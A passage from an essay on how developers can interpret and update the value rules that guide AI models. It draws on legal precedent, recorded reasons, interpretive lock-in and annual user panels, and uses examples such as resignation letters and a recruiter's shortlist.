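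They reply directly to He and colleagues that when models disagree about whether a reply benefits humanity, the disagreement reflects a moral question on which reasonable people differ. They would be more worried if every model gave the same verdict, because the agreement would hide that question.

This is a good objection to making agreement the goal, but it overstates what the models' disagreement shows. If five models disagree about whether a reply on spreadsheets indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the most likely explanation is that the rule fits the case badly, not that there are five defensible moral positions. Some questions also have to be settled. The recruiter has to interview someone, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. A team can meet the remaining demand, that somebody should know about the choice and be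 able to challenge it. For example, the recruiter's software could show her how the shortlist changes under three meanings of "qualified" and ask her to pick one before it ranks anybody.

### Precedents and recorded reasons

More specific rules are the easiest remedy to test, and they work well when disagreement comes from careless wording. The rule "May suggest once that the user wait, then must write the letter" leaves much less room for dispute than "must respect the user's autonomy". But someone had to choose one meaning of autonomy to write the more specific rule, and it gives no guidance about the woman's husband.

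Teams can also add worked cases and treat them as precedents. In Caputo's account of judging, a judge starts with the written rule and then studies how earlier courts applied it. Each decision makes the rule's meaning more specific, and precedents bind even later judges who disagree with them. But several readings may fit all the precedents equally well, and the judge then has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy.

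Suppose a developer has decided how an assistant should handle two requests for a resignation letter. If the user has planned her resignation for months, the assistant writes the letter at once. If the user is furious after a meeting, it first suggests waiting. These decisions could mean that the assistant should question people who are upset, or that it should question people whose decision may not really be their own. The two readings lead to different responses to a calm woman whose husband is dictating her messages, because only under the second would the assistant question her.

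A developer should therefore choose precedents on which plausible readings diverge, and disagreement scores can help find them. For example, He and colleagues used the conversations that most divided their judges to guide the rewriting. A developer could give the same kind of conversations to a panel of users to decide. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related method for content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of one policy to a post. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy. They also speculate that a model could decide whether a new case is more like an allowed example or a forbidden one, but they report no test of this.

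Precedents are more useful when they include reasons. If the developer had written "we suggested waiting because anger may not reflect what she wants", a later reader would know that the developer intended the second reading. Courts use legislatures' records in a similar way, though He and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about how far to rely on them. Committee members may vote for the same rule for different reasons, so a developer should record dissent as well as the majority's reason.

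### When values change

A precedent can outlast the values behind it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of *interpretive lock-in*, in which an early interpretation of a word spreads through documents and datasets until it is hard to change. For example, if researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", the way the model applies the word becomes the standard that later systems learn from. Some judges guard against lock-in by deciding only the dispute in front of them and leaving larger questions open. A developer could similarly limit a precedent by stating which facts it depends on and setting a date to review it.

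Lawyers disagree about who should update old rules. The legal scholar William Eskridge, whom He and colleagues discuss, argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes in light of current social and political conditions. The case for letting judges update the law is strongest when legislatures are slow to act. A company can rewrite its rules quickly, so it has less reason to let a model update them on its own. It should also publish each change, as with system prompts.

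The team also has to distinguish a change in people's values from a change in the software. Different models apply the same principle differently, so replacing one can change what "autonomy" means in practice even if people's values haven't changed. To tell the two apart, the team could keep a fixed set of cases, run them through every new model, and show them to a new panel of users each year. Suppose the old model asked the woman whether anyone was pressuring her and the new one doesn't. If the panel still wants the question, the new model has a fault that the team needs to fix. If most of the panel now finds the question intrusive, the team has to find out why before it changes the precedent. People may have come to value privacy more, or they may have grown used to husbands reading their wives' messages.
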